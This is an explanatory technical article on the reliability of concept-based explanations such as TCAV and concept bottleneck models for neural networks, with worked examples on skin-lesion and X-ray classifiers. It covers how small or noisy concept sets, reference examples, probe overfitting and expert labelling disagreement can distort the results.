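# Reliability of concept-based explanations for neural networks trained on small or noisy data

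## What a concept-based explanation claims and how it is computed

A concept-based explanation describes what a neural network responds to in terms of concepts, which are properties that people can name and label in an input, such as "stripes" in a photograph of an animal or "bone spur" in an X-ray. Heat maps, the more familiar way of explaining an image classifier, show which pixels mattered for a prediction but not what the network found there. A concept-based explanation names what the network found, although the name can be wrong. Researchers produce these explanations either by analysing a trained network using a small set of labelled examples or by building a network that has to predict named concepts before it predicts anything else.

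Dermatologists read irregular streaks, brown-black extensions scattered unevenly along the edge of a lesion, as a clue to melanoma, while regular streaks suggest a benign lesion. In *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020) examined a publicly available network for skin tumours and concluded that it uses signs of this kind "in the correct way". Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, later ran a similar analysis on their own melanoma network, with 70 labelled photographs for each concept. Their results also looked medically sound at first, because the irregular and atypical signs scored high for the malignant class. Then they compared the directions inside the network that should have represented the signs. The directions for opposites, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, were often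 more alike than those for any other pair. They concluded that none of their scores for the medical concepts could be meaningful, even though a doctor who saw only the scores would have found them plausible.

### From activations to a score

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. The analyst picks one layer and splits the network after it into two functions, f and h. The first function, f, takes an input x and produces the chosen layer's activations, f(x). The second, h, turns those activations into one output for each class, and hₖ is the output for class k before the network converts its outputs into probabilities.

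*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the procedure that most later work builds on. The analyst collects concept examples, which show the concept, and reference examples, which are either random images or images labelled as lacking it. Together they form the concept set. The analyst runs all of them through the network and records the activations at the chosen layer. The analyst then trains a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier, to tell the concept examples from the reference examples using those activations. The network stays unchanged. Probe accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe classifies correctly.

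A linear probe splits the space of activations with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the concept examples. Analysts then treat this vector, v, as the network's internal version of the concept. Some methods do without a classifier and subtract one average from another:

v = (mean activations of the concept examples) − (mean activations of the reference examples)

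Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) proved in *Concept activation vectors* that ridge regression, a common linear probe, gives nearly the same direction as this subtraction when its regularisation is strong and the two groups are equal in size. In general, as the subtraction illustrates, the reference examples determine the direction as much as the concept examples do, even though the direction is named only after the concept.

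With the CAV in hand, the analyst asks how the class output would change if the activations moved a very small step along it. This is the sensitivity of class k to the concept for the input x:

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [hₖ(f(x) + εv) − hₖ(f(x))] / ε = ∇hₖ(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇hₖ lists the rates at which the class output changes as each activation changes. The sensitivity is the dot product of this gradient with the CAV. A positive sensitivity means that a step towards the concept raises the class output, and a negative one means that the step lowers it.

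Sensitivity belongs to a single input. To describe a whole class, Kim and colleagues counted signs. Their TCAV score, named after "testing with concept activation vectors", is a fraction:

TCAV score = (number of inputs of class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs of class k)

A score near 1 means a step along the CAV raises the class output for almost every input of the class. A score near 0 usually means the step lowers the output for almost all of them, and a score around 0.5 suggests no consistent effect.

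A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a layer has only two activations, the CAV is (0.8, 0.6), and the class contains five images.

| Image | Gradient | Sensitivity with CAV (0.8, 0.6) | Sensitivity with CAV (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| 5 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| TCAV score | | 4/5 = 0.8 | 2/5 = 0.4 |

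With the CAV (0.8, 0.6), four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.8. The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so image 5, at 0.1, and image 1, at 0.8, count equally, and the strong negative effect in image 4 lowers the score no more than a weak one would. The average sensitivity is only 0.18. A score of 0.8 therefore shows that the effect is common within the class, but not how strong it is. Kim and colleagues noted that a measure could take magnitude into account, but counting signs became the standard.

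The last column repeats the calculation with a slightly different CAV, (0.6, 0.8), about 16 degrees away from the original. The sensitivities for images 3 and 5, which were close to zero, change sign. The score drops to 0.4, and a reader would conclude that the concept works mildly against the class instead of strongly for it. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, attribute this change to the jump in the count at zero. They propose replacing the count with a smooth function, so that a sensitivity near zero contributes about one half. They also point out that a sensitivity of exactly zero counts the same as a negative one, so a network that is completely insensitive to a concept can get a score of 0, which would normally mean that the concept works against the class.

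### What the original study did with the method

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Many of the results matched common sense, such as red mattering for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Others exposed bias, such as a strong link between the concept "female" and the class "apron". For the class "dumbbell", they collected 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine and found that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts they tried. Earlier visualisations of such a network had shown dumbbells with an arm attached, so 30 pictures per concept were enough to find a link that other evidence supported.

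They also tested TCAV on a case where they knew roughly what the right answer was. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested each network on pictures without captions to find out whether it relied on the picture or the caption. The TCAV scores for the cab and cucumber classes closely followed these results. When 50 people used heat maps to judge which concept was more important, they were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

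The medical application concerned diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness. The network graded photographs of the retina from level 0 (no disease) to level 4 (the most advanced form), and a medical expert advised on the results. For level 4, the signs that doctors use scored high and a sign without diagnostic value scored low. For level 1, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher level scored relatively high. This fits the network's errors, since it often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The expert said she would like to tell the model to give the sign less weight at level 1. The method is attractive in medicine because an expert can see a named reason for an error and propose a correction. The match between the score and the errors suggests that the sign contributed to them, but Kim and colleagues did not alter the network to see whether the errors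 went away.

### Networks that predict through concepts

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) builds the concepts into the network instead of looking for them afterwards. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) writes the prediction as f(g(x)), where g (unlike in the notation above) turns the input into a list of predicted concepts and f predicts the class from that list alone. Training requires concept labels as well as class labels. The two parts can be trained separately, with f using the true concept labels; one after the other, with f using the concepts that g predicts; or jointly, with a weight that balances concept accuracy against task accuracy. Koh and colleagues tested the design on knee X-rays, with 10 clinical concepts such as joint space narrowing, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. On the X-rays, the bottleneck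 models did as well as or slightly better than an ordinary network. On the birds, the best bottleneck model had an error of 19.9 per cent, against 17.5 per cent for the ordinary network. The bottleneck models also predicted the concepts more accurately than linear probes applied to the ordinary network, with a concept error on the birds of about 3 per cent against 9 per cent. The main practical gain is that a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that value by hand and see how the prediction changes. A post-hoc CBM adds a concept layer to an already trained network, which stays fixed. Both versions depend on concept labels, and noise in those labels causes problems of its own.

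### Three claims in one sentence

"The network relies on irregular streaks" sounds like a single statement. It combines three, and each needs its own evidence.

- **Encoding:** the network's activations contain information about whether irregular streaks are present.
- **Alignment:** the CAV stands for irregular streaks and not for something that tends to occur with them.
- **Use:** the network's decision depends on irregular streaks.

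Probe accuracy helps show whether a network encodes a concept. If a probe can tell streaked lesions from others in held-out images, the activations contain something that separates the two groups. Low accuracy is harder to interpret. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) explain that a linear probe may find nothing either because the network has not learned the concept or because it represents the concept in a form that no single direction captures. In both cases, the analyst can see from the low accuracy that the probe has failed.

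A failure of alignment is easier to miss, because the probe can still be accurate. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues define concept alignment as the degree to which a CAV captures the intended concept. To test whether accuracy measures it, they trained probes for 148 everyday concepts without any positive examples of the concept. In their place, they used only images that an ordinary probe had wrongly accepted. These probes still averaged 74 per cent accuracy, against 81 per cent for the ordinary ones. Most of a probe's apparent success in recognising a concept can therefore come from things that often appear with it, such as grass and fences around a horse.

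Earlier work on language processing found that a network can encode information without using it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the data every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on one of these networks still recovered tense from new sentences with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent for a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from word representations learned in earlier training on other text. Medical image networks can probably also carry information that their task does not require, because they often start from a network trained on everyday photographs, as the one used by Nicolson and colleagues did.

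Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image network trained to count simple shapes and found that what a probe can decode may differ from what the network uses. In the last layers, a probe could decode the count from the image patches containing shapes more than 90 per cent of the time, but replacing those patches' activations with ones from another image did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe decoded the count poorly from the same patches, but replacing their activations did change the answer. Probe accuracy therefore can't be treated as a measure of whether a network uses the information, though one network tested on artificial images gives little evidence of how common the mismatch is. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, makes the same distinction, noting that activations can hold leftover information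 that later layers never access.

TCAV goes further than a probe because it computes sensitivity from the part of the network that produces the decision. Schnoor and colleagues, in *α-TCAV*, therefore use probe accuracy to judge whether the network encodes a concept, and sensitivity to judge whether it uses the concept. This pairing leaves out alignment, which is whether the direction represents the concept. Sensitivity measures the network's response to a direction, so it is evidence about irregular streaks only if the direction represents irregular streaks.

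Nicolson and colleagues demonstrated the problem with artificial images of coloured and textured shapes. In one version of the data, only triangles could be red. The concept "red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour was irrelevant to that class. The network had classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so it was unlikely to depend on red. The score was high because the CAV for "red" overlapped with the CAV for "triangle".

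Even with a perfectly aligned CAV, a positive sensitivity doesn't show that the concept contributed to the network's decision, because a derivative describes a hypothetical step. For example, a lesion without streaks can have a positive sensitivity to streaks. The output would rise if the activations moved in that direction, but streaks contributed nothing to the actual decision. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, and confirming them by interventions or other methods. It lists TCAV among the approaches that bring probe directions closer to causal relevance. This seems fair, because TCAV gives better evidence than a probe that the network uses a concept, but weaker evidence than changing the input or the network and observing the result.

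A CBM, by contrast, computes its class prediction from the predicted concepts, so the prediction depends on those values by design. This does not guarantee that a value labelled "bone spur" responds to bone spurs, and Koh and colleagues state that corrections by hand are valid only to the extent that predicted and true concepts agree.

### Where the data can be small or wrong

Four collections of data go into a TCAV score, and a defect in each does different damage.

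**The network's training data** affect encoding before anyone collects a concept example. A network that saw few lesions with streaks, or learned from unreliable diagnoses, may never have formed a usable representation of streaks. Training data can also undermine alignment. When Nicolson and colleagues made red and triangles occur only together, the CAVs for the two concepts became almost as similar as repeated CAVs for a single concept. Labelling the concept examples more carefully might not have separated them, because the network could do its task without distinguishing them. A surprising explanation can still be correct when the training data are poor. In the retinopathy study, the odd score at level 1 may well have correctly described a network that had learned the wrong thing.

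**The concept examples** are usually the scarcest, because someone with the right knowledge has to label them. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, put the average at about 50 per concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images. A layer often has many more activations than that, so the probe can pick up accidental differences. With 50 concept examples and 50 reference examples, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that a probe could separate the training images perfectly for all 148 of their concepts. Having few examples mainly threatens alignment, and wrong labels make this worse. If some streaks labelled "irregular" are in fact regular, the CAV drifts towards streaks in general. Too few examples can also make an encoded concept look absent. Lucieri and colleagues had two skin image collections, one with 237 images of irregular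 streaks and another with 30 images of streaks of any type. On the smaller collection, many of their concept probes did little better than the random baseline, which they attributed to the number of examples.

**The reference examples** are easy to collect, and analysts tend to give them less thought, but they also threaten alignment. Nicolson and colleagues suspected that their results for regular and irregular signs were similar because both probes had used the same images, those labelled as lacking the sign, for contrast. A probe trained that way may learn only "some vascular structure is visible" and not "irregular". Random reference images avoid the shared contrast but make the score depend on which images are drawn. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a different draw can change a score from 0.7 to 0.5 for the same network and concept. Because of this variation, Kim and colleagues advised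 repeated runs and a significance test.

**The inputs scored** are the images of the class over which the analyst counts positive sensitivities. They don't influence the CAV, so defects in them affect the claim about use but not those about encoding and alignment. If the class is rare, the score depends on a handful of images, and if some have the wrong diagnosis, the score describes a mixture of classes. Suppose one of the five images in the worked example belongs to another class. Removing it raises the score from 0.8 to 1 if it is image 4 and lowers the score to 0.75 if it is any other image.

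## Collecting and labelling the concept examples

A concept-based explanation can include only the concepts that somebody chose and labelled. Analysts often test whatever concepts are already labelled in an existing image collection. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied this practice for TCAV and several related methods. They tested whether the explanation of a network changes with the image collection, whether the concepts are easy enough for a network to learn, and how many concepts people can handle.

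### Which concepts to test

In medicine, a concept should matter to the diagnosis. Dermatologists examine pigmented lesions by dermoscopy, using a lighted hand-held magnifier. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 40 studies in which pseudopods (finger-like projections at the edge of a lesion) and shiny white structures were highly specific for melanoma (benign lesions rarely have them). Such signs are good candidates for concepts because a doctor could interpret a finding that the network ignored them.

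The network must also be able to recognise the concept. If it identifies bathrooms by their toilets and showers, it should recognise toilets and showers at least as easily as bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption on the concepts in Broden. For each concept, they trained a linear classifier on the features of a network pretrained on everyday photographs. They compared these classifiers with a scene classifier for 365 classes, using average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the images that show something above those that do not. They adjusted the scores as if all concepts and classes were equally rare. The median was 7.6 per cent for the concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scenes. On the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues had used for their bottleneck models, it was 2.3 per cent for the attributes and 65.9 per cent for the species.

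Explanations might still have relied on the easier concepts. To check, Ramaswamy and colleagues picked ten scenes at random and listed the five concepts with the most weight in each scene's explanation. Of these 50 concepts, 36 were harder to learn than the scene they were meant to explain. For bathrooms and kitchens, all five were harder.

A network that recognises bathrooms well and screen doors badly probably does not recognise bathrooms by first detecting screen doors. A low score for screen doors does not prove this, because many unreliable cues can add up to a reliable prediction, and the score may also be low because the concept labels are scarce or faulty. But the resulting advice, to use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, takes little effort to follow. Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval*, likewise recommend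 redefining or dropping any concept for which the probe has low accuracy.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online to find out how many concepts people can handle. Each participant saw ten images. Some participants ticked the concepts they recognised from a list of 8, 16 or 32, and the researchers used their answers to calculate which of four classes the explanation would favour. Others received ten example images per class instead of concepts.

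| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Network's class identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

The paper sets an upper limit of 32 concepts, based mainly on a question about preferences. In response, 82 per cent of participants chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6 per cent chose 64. Accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts, but recognition had already dropped by more than 10 percentage points at 16. The participants also knew little about machine learning and were judging everyday scenes, so a radiologist who knows the signs by heart may cope with more concepts. Later work has adopted the limit without settling these doubts. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors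 of Vision Models* (2026) compares its own explanations with the limit and reports that most contain eight concepts or fewer, but counting concepts does not test whether people understand them. A list of ten clinical signs, like the one Koh and colleagues used for knee X-rays, is well within the limit.

### Where the examples come from

Broden combines several image collections. Ramaswamy and colleagues used two of them, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), to explain the same scene classifier twice. They first used a simple model that predicts the network's output from the concept labels. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. They then applied NetDissect, which names individual neurons after the concepts that activate them. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different names from the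 two collections, including one named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

For TCAV, they compared the CAVs of 32 fairly common concepts. The probes worked well on both collections. Given a random image with the concept and a random image without it, a probe ranks the two correctly about 92 per cent of the time on ADE20k and 88 per cent on Pascal. But the cosine similarity between the two CAVs for the same concept, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, averaged less than 0.1. That corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees, and in the worked example of the previous section 16 degrees were enough to halve a TCAV score.

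Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the image collections differ too much in content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of the ADE20k images. The researchers recommend concept examples that resemble the network's training data, but concede that few labelled collections exist. They tested each method on only one network.

Later studies confirm that the source of the images matters, though they find less disagreement. Tětková and colleagues trained CAVs for five everyday concepts, such as "bicycle" and "sheep", on images from Wikimedia Commons and again on Pascal images. The cosine similarity between the two sets of CAVs was 0.15 to 0.35 for pretrained networks and 0.2 to 0.5 for networks fine-tuned on a task. CAVs trained on the same source with different random reference images had a similarity of 0.7 to 0.85. The Wikimedia probes still classified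 Pascal images with an accuracy of 65 to 97 per cent in the later layers. A probe can therefore perform well on a second collection even though its direction differs considerably from that of a probe trained on that collection.

Part of the disagreement between two CAVs is sampling noise. Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, computed CAVs for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, from two large chest X-ray collections. Each CAV used 250 images with the finding and 250 without. The similarity between single CAVs was 0.10 across collections and only 0.22 to 0.27 within the same collection. Averaging several CAVs raised it to about 0.41 across collections and 0.97 within a collection. Maksudov and colleagues take this as evidence that the concept is stable across collections. However, the averaged directions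 from the two collections are still 66 degrees apart, and more images from the same sources would not close that gap. Their network only reconstructs images, so a diagnostic network might give different values.

In medicine, analysts rarely have much choice about where their concept examples come from. Lucieri, Dengel and Ahmed (2023), in *Translating theory into practice*, trained skin lesion classifiers on 23,868 images from a public archive. The archive had too few concept labels, so they took the concept examples from another collection of 1,011 lesions. For diabetic retinopathy, they trained on one collection of retinal photographs and took the concepts from another with only 400 images, merging related signs until each concept had at least 45 examples. Analysts can partly test for a mismatch between the training images and the concept examples. The mismatch does most damage when the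 concept examples come from one collection and the reference examples from another, because a probe can then separate them by camera or image quality. Brown and Kvinge, in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, found that adding even random noise to the concept images shifts TCAV results. Anyone who can alter the concept examples can also deliberately change the explanation without changing the network.

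### What to contrast them with

Random reference examples and examples labelled "absent" put different questions to the probe, as the table shows for irregular streaks.

| Reference examples | Question for the probe | What it may learn instead |
|---|---|---|
| Random everyday photographs | What sets these images apart from pictures in general? | The look of any dermoscopic image |
| Lesions labelled as lacking irregular streaks | What sets these lesions apart from other lesions? | Streaks of any kind, or other signs of melanoma |
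| Lesions with regular streaks | What sets irregular streaks apart from regular ones? | Other signs that differ between malignant and benign lesions |

Random images can also come from the same collection as the concept examples. Some will then show the concept, but this does little harm if the CAV is a difference between averages. For example, if the concept is irregular streaks and a tenth of the random lesion images show them, the difference becomes a tenth shorter but on average keeps its direction. The choice of collection therefore matters more than whether a few random images show the concept.

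The last row of the table describes what Kim and colleagues call a relative CAV, which uses examples of a related concept as the reference. To isolate stripes, for example, they used dotted and meshed textures. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) describes the result as a vector that points from the activations of one concept to those of the other. A relative CAV suits clinical distinctions such as that between regular and irregular streaks, and the melanoma case in the previous section suggests what can go wrong without one. However, it does not show whether the network responds to streaks as such, because both groups of examples have them.

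*What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) illustrates why the contrast is important. A picture of a camel with a certain texture and pattern could be an example of the shape, the texture or the pattern. A counterexample showing a rabbit with the same texture and pattern rules those two out, leaving only the shape. In the study, vision-language models, which process both images and text, scored at most 0.58 when they saw only the positive example or only the counterexamples. Probes are much simpler, but the same logic applies to them, so the best reference examples match the concept examples in everything except the concept.

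That includes the diagnosis. If most lesions with irregular streaks in the concept set are melanomas and most reference lesions are benign, the CAV points partly towards melanoma, and the score is misleading for the same reason as with "red" and "triangle" in the previous section. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) therefore requires classes to be balanced within the concept set. The analyst may have only a handful of images of rare combinations, such as benign lesions with irregular streaks.

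Some methods are meant to avoid the choice of reference examples. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey, describes one that averages the activations of the concept examples alone. This is equivalent to subtracting a reference average of zero, so the CAV keeps everything the concept images share with ordinary images. Another method, FastCAV, subtracts the average of all concept and reference examples from the concept average. In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor and colleagues proved that this gives the same direction as subtracting the reference average, so FastCAV depends just as much on the reference examples.

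### How many examples

Kim and colleagues linked dumbbells with arms using only 30 pictures, but it isn't safe to assume that 30 is always enough. Tětková and colleagues compared probes trained with 30, 50, 200 and 1,000 concept examples. With 30 or 50, accuracy was fairly low and, for some concepts, varied considerably between layers. It became steadier with larger sets and was highest with 1,000. Many medical concept sets are near the lower end of this range.

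Random reference examples are easier to add than concept examples, and Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of a CAV falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of reference examples. But the concept examples also contribute variation. With 50 concept examples, that variation remains no matter how many reference examples are added.

### Who labels them

Anyone can label stripes, but only a trained person can label an atypical pigment network, and trained people often disagree. The usual measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance. Suppose dermatologists A and B examine the same 100 lesions for irregular streaks:

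| | B: present | B: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: present | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| A: absent | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 15 + 65 = 80 lesions, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Each marks a quarter of the lesions as positive. If they did so independently of each other, they would both say "present" in 0.25 × 0.25 of cases and both say "absent" in 0.75 × 0.75, which makes a chance agreement of 0.625. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they achieve:

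κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. On one common scale, values below 0.4 are poor, values from 0.4 to 0.75 are fair to good, and higher values are excellent.

The invented example is close to real results. In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues, 2022), five dermatologists with varying experience assessed 200 images. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was highest for shiny white streaks, at 0.55. It was 0.45 for streaks and pseudopods, 0.42 for an atypical pigment network, 0.35 for a blue-white veil and only 0.05 for structureless brown areas.

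Labellers with more expertise still disagree. *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* (Kentley, Weber and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which five dermoscopy experts from a pool of 20 judged each of 248 images. Clinicians had submitted the images as clear examples of particular signs, yet agreement was poor to moderate for all but 7 of the 31 signs. Merging related signs into broader groups improved agreement, with a median kappa of 0.30 for dots, 0.62 for network structures and 0.77 for vessels. But merging also removes the difference between regular and irregular dots or typical and atypical networks, which is often what the doctor wants to know about. Shiny white structures were the most reliable sign for Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues, but Kentley and colleagues left that group out because agreement was very poor and examples were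 few. An analyst therefore can't rely on published results to tell whether a sign is reliable and should measure agreement on the concept set itself.

Kappa can be low even when labellers rarely disagree. In *Independent Multicentre Validation of the ‘Six‐Point’ Model for Malignant Transformation Risk*, a study of abnormal mouth tissue, pathologists agreed completely on whether cell nuclei were unusually dark in 91 per cent of samples, but kappa was 0.33. This can happen when nearly all samples fall into the same category, because chance agreement is then very high. It is therefore best to report the raw table along with kappa. A low kappa is still a warning for a probe, because half of the training examples usually come from the rarer category, where disagreements affect a larger share of the labels.

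The disagreement between A and B in the table can make a probe's accuracy misleading. Suppose the analyst uses A's labels, but B is always right. Ten of the 25 concept examples would then lack the concept. On a test set with equal numbers of A's positive and negative cases, a probe that copied A perfectly would score 100 per cent against A's labels and 73 per cent against B's. A probe that had learned the true concept perfectly would score only 73 per cent against A's labels, and the analyst might discard it. If A were the only rater, probe accuracy would not reveal that the first probe had learned A's errors or that the second was correct.

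If A's errors are random label noise, meaning that they have nothing to do with the content of the image, more data can compensate for them. Sixty per cent of A's concept examples and 13 per cent of A's reference examples have streaks. The difference between the two averages is then, on average:

(0.60 − 0.13) × true difference = 0.47 × true difference

The vector still points in the correct direction but is less than half as long. Its length is multiplied by kappa because A and B marked the same number of lesions. The chance variation between images stays about the same, so the analyst needs roughly four and a half times as many examples to determine the direction equally well.

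Experts' errors are unlikely to be random in this sense. Kentley and colleagues found that people took longest to answer on images that divided opinion, which suggests that the disagreement depends on what the image shows and that the label noise is therefore systematic. If A tends to see irregular streaks in dark lesions, the CAV tilts towards darkness, and more labels from A only give a more precise estimate of the wrong direction.

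Labels from several people help if their labelling habits differ. For their reference labels, Kentley and colleagues counted a sign as present if at least three of five experts had marked it and as absent if none had. For dots, this gave 61 positive and 93 negative images and left 94 undecided. The same rule would give a cleaner concept set, but probe accuracy on such a set applies only to clear cases. Even large public collections often lack labels from several people. For a 2018 competition on skin images, one clinician labelled the signs in 2,595 images, and all 23 submitted algorithms performed very poorly, probably for that reason.

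### Getting by with fewer expert labels

Crowds can label some signs after brief training. Kentley and colleagues collected 139,731 ratings through a phone app that turns labelling into a competition, and excluded users who got fewer than 83 per cent of the check images right. The median kappa between individual users and the majority of a group of dermatologists ranged from 0.71 for dots to 0.84 for network structures. Many users had some medical background, and the study covered only the broad groups of signs. Users also learn to reproduce the judgements of the experts who supply the training images, so the approach relies on those experts being right.

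Knowledge graphs, which are databases of things and how they relate, can help collect examples of everyday concepts. In the system built by Tětková and colleagues, a user who types "house" first chooses between the building, the television drama, the music genre and the US House of Representatives. The system then retrieves images tagged with that meaning and lets the user move to a broader or narrower term. Probes trained on these images were at least as accurate as those trained on Pascal images for most of the five concepts tested. The method assumes that tagged images exist and that the tags are correct. A medical knowledge graph can supply concept names, but somebody still has to label the images.

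Text can replace the concept images. *TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) uses CLIP, a model that represents images and sentences in a shared space. It trains two linear layers, one to convert the features of the network under study into CLIP features and one to convert them back. CLIP then encodes a sentence such as "heart size continues to be mildly enlarged", and the second layer converts the encoding into the CAV. If the rest of the network is linear, the gradient is the same for every input, so calculating the sensitivity requires no images either.

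The researchers tested the method on a network that detects lung and heart conditions in chest X-rays, ranking 5,000 sentences from radiology reports by sensitivity. They then trained a biased version on data that excluded every patient who had atelectasis but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. For the biased version, 44 of the 50 highest-ranking sentences for atelectasis mentioned such devices, compared with 13 for the original. The method therefore detected a strong, deliberately introduced bias without any labelled concept images.

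Other high-ranking sentences had no obvious link to their class, such as one about a broken wire in the breastbone. The network may have responded to something unexpected, which the analyst would want to know, but an error in the conversion between the two models or noise in the gradient could produce the same result. TextCAVs assume that the vision-language model represents the clinical term correctly and that a linear layer can translate between the models. Labels made by vision-language models depend on the first assumption too. Since TextCAVs train no probe on labelled images, there is no probe accuracy to give a first warning of failure. A few dozen images labelled by experts are still worth having, if only to check whether the CAV derived from the text separates images that show the concept from those that don't.

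## Training the probe and reading its accuracy

The analyst trains the probe on the labelled concept set and obtains an accuracy and a CAV. Small or noisy concept sets affect the two differently, and the most accurate probe does not always give the best CAV.

### Why accuracy on the training examples is uninformative

When three points in a plane are each coloured red or blue, a straight line can always separate the two colours, provided the points do not all lie on one line. With four points this can fail. If the corners of a square alternate between red and blue, for example, no straight line separates them by colour. More generally, a flat boundary in d dimensions can separate up to d + 1 points under any labelling, provided the points are in general position, which means roughly that no three lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on.

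The proof is a count of equations. A linear probe has one weight for each activation and one offset, b. Suppose that it should produce the value yᵢ, which is +1 for a concept example and −1 for a reference example, from the activations aᵢ:

w · aᵢ + b = yᵢ

The probe has d + 1 trainable parameters, and each example adds one equation. If there are at most d + 1 examples and they are in general position, the equations have a solution for any set of labels.

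Most layers have far more activations than a concept set has images. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) report 100,352 activations for the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and 1,049,600 for the last layer of a more recent model. They trained each probe on 60 concept images and 60 random images, so it had more than 100,000 weights to fit to 120 examples. Such a probe can reach 100 per cent accuracy on its training images even if the labels are assigned at random. The perfect separation that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found on their training images is therefore not evidence that the layer encodes the concept.

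Averaging each feature over all positions in the image (pooling) reduces the ResNet50 layer to 2,048 activations, still many more than the 120 examples. Even with twice as many examples as adjustable parameters, a flat boundary can separate half of all possible labellings, so training accuracy is informative only when there are several times as many examples as activations.

Perfect separation also leaves the direction undetermined, because many boundaries fit the training examples equally well. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used logistic regression without regularisation, meaning without a penalty on large weights. When the groups are perfectly separated, the weights can then grow indefinitely while the fit keeps improving, so the result depends on the optimisation algorithm. Stochastic gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the widest gap between the groups, while Adam gives noticeably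 different solutions. Two analysts with the same images and network can therefore get different CAVs because of a software setting that neither reports.

### Getting a usable figure from few examples

The probe's accuracy should be measured on examples that were not used to train it. Medical collections should be split by patient rather than by image. A patient may have contributed several photographs of one lesion, and if some are in the training set and others in the test set, the probe can succeed by recognising the lesion instead of the concept. Similarly, if the concept set comes from several hospitals, holding one out entirely shows whether the probe still works with different equipment and patients.

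Setting aside 40 of 100 examples for testing wastes much of a small concept set. Cross-validation avoids this by dividing the patients into, say, five groups. The analyst trains the probe on four groups, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been the test set once. The accuracy is then based on every example. The final CAV usually comes from a probe trained on all the examples, so the cross-validated accuracy describes the training procedure rather than that exact vector.

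Choices such as the layer or the strength of regularisation must not depend on the test examples either. Suppose an analyst tries ten layers and reports the best one. If all ten probes are right 75 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the best will score about 85 per cent on average on a test set of 40. In practice the probes' errors overlap, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. The analyst can avoid it by choosing the layer with a second round of cross-validation inside the training groups.

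The test set should contain equal numbers of concept and reference examples, or the analyst should average the accuracies for the two groups. Otherwise, with 50 concept examples and 950 reference examples, a probe that always predicts "absent" is right 95 per cent of the time. Schnoor and colleagues note that adding random reference images to stabilise the CAV makes this problem worse, because the error of such a probe then approaches zero.

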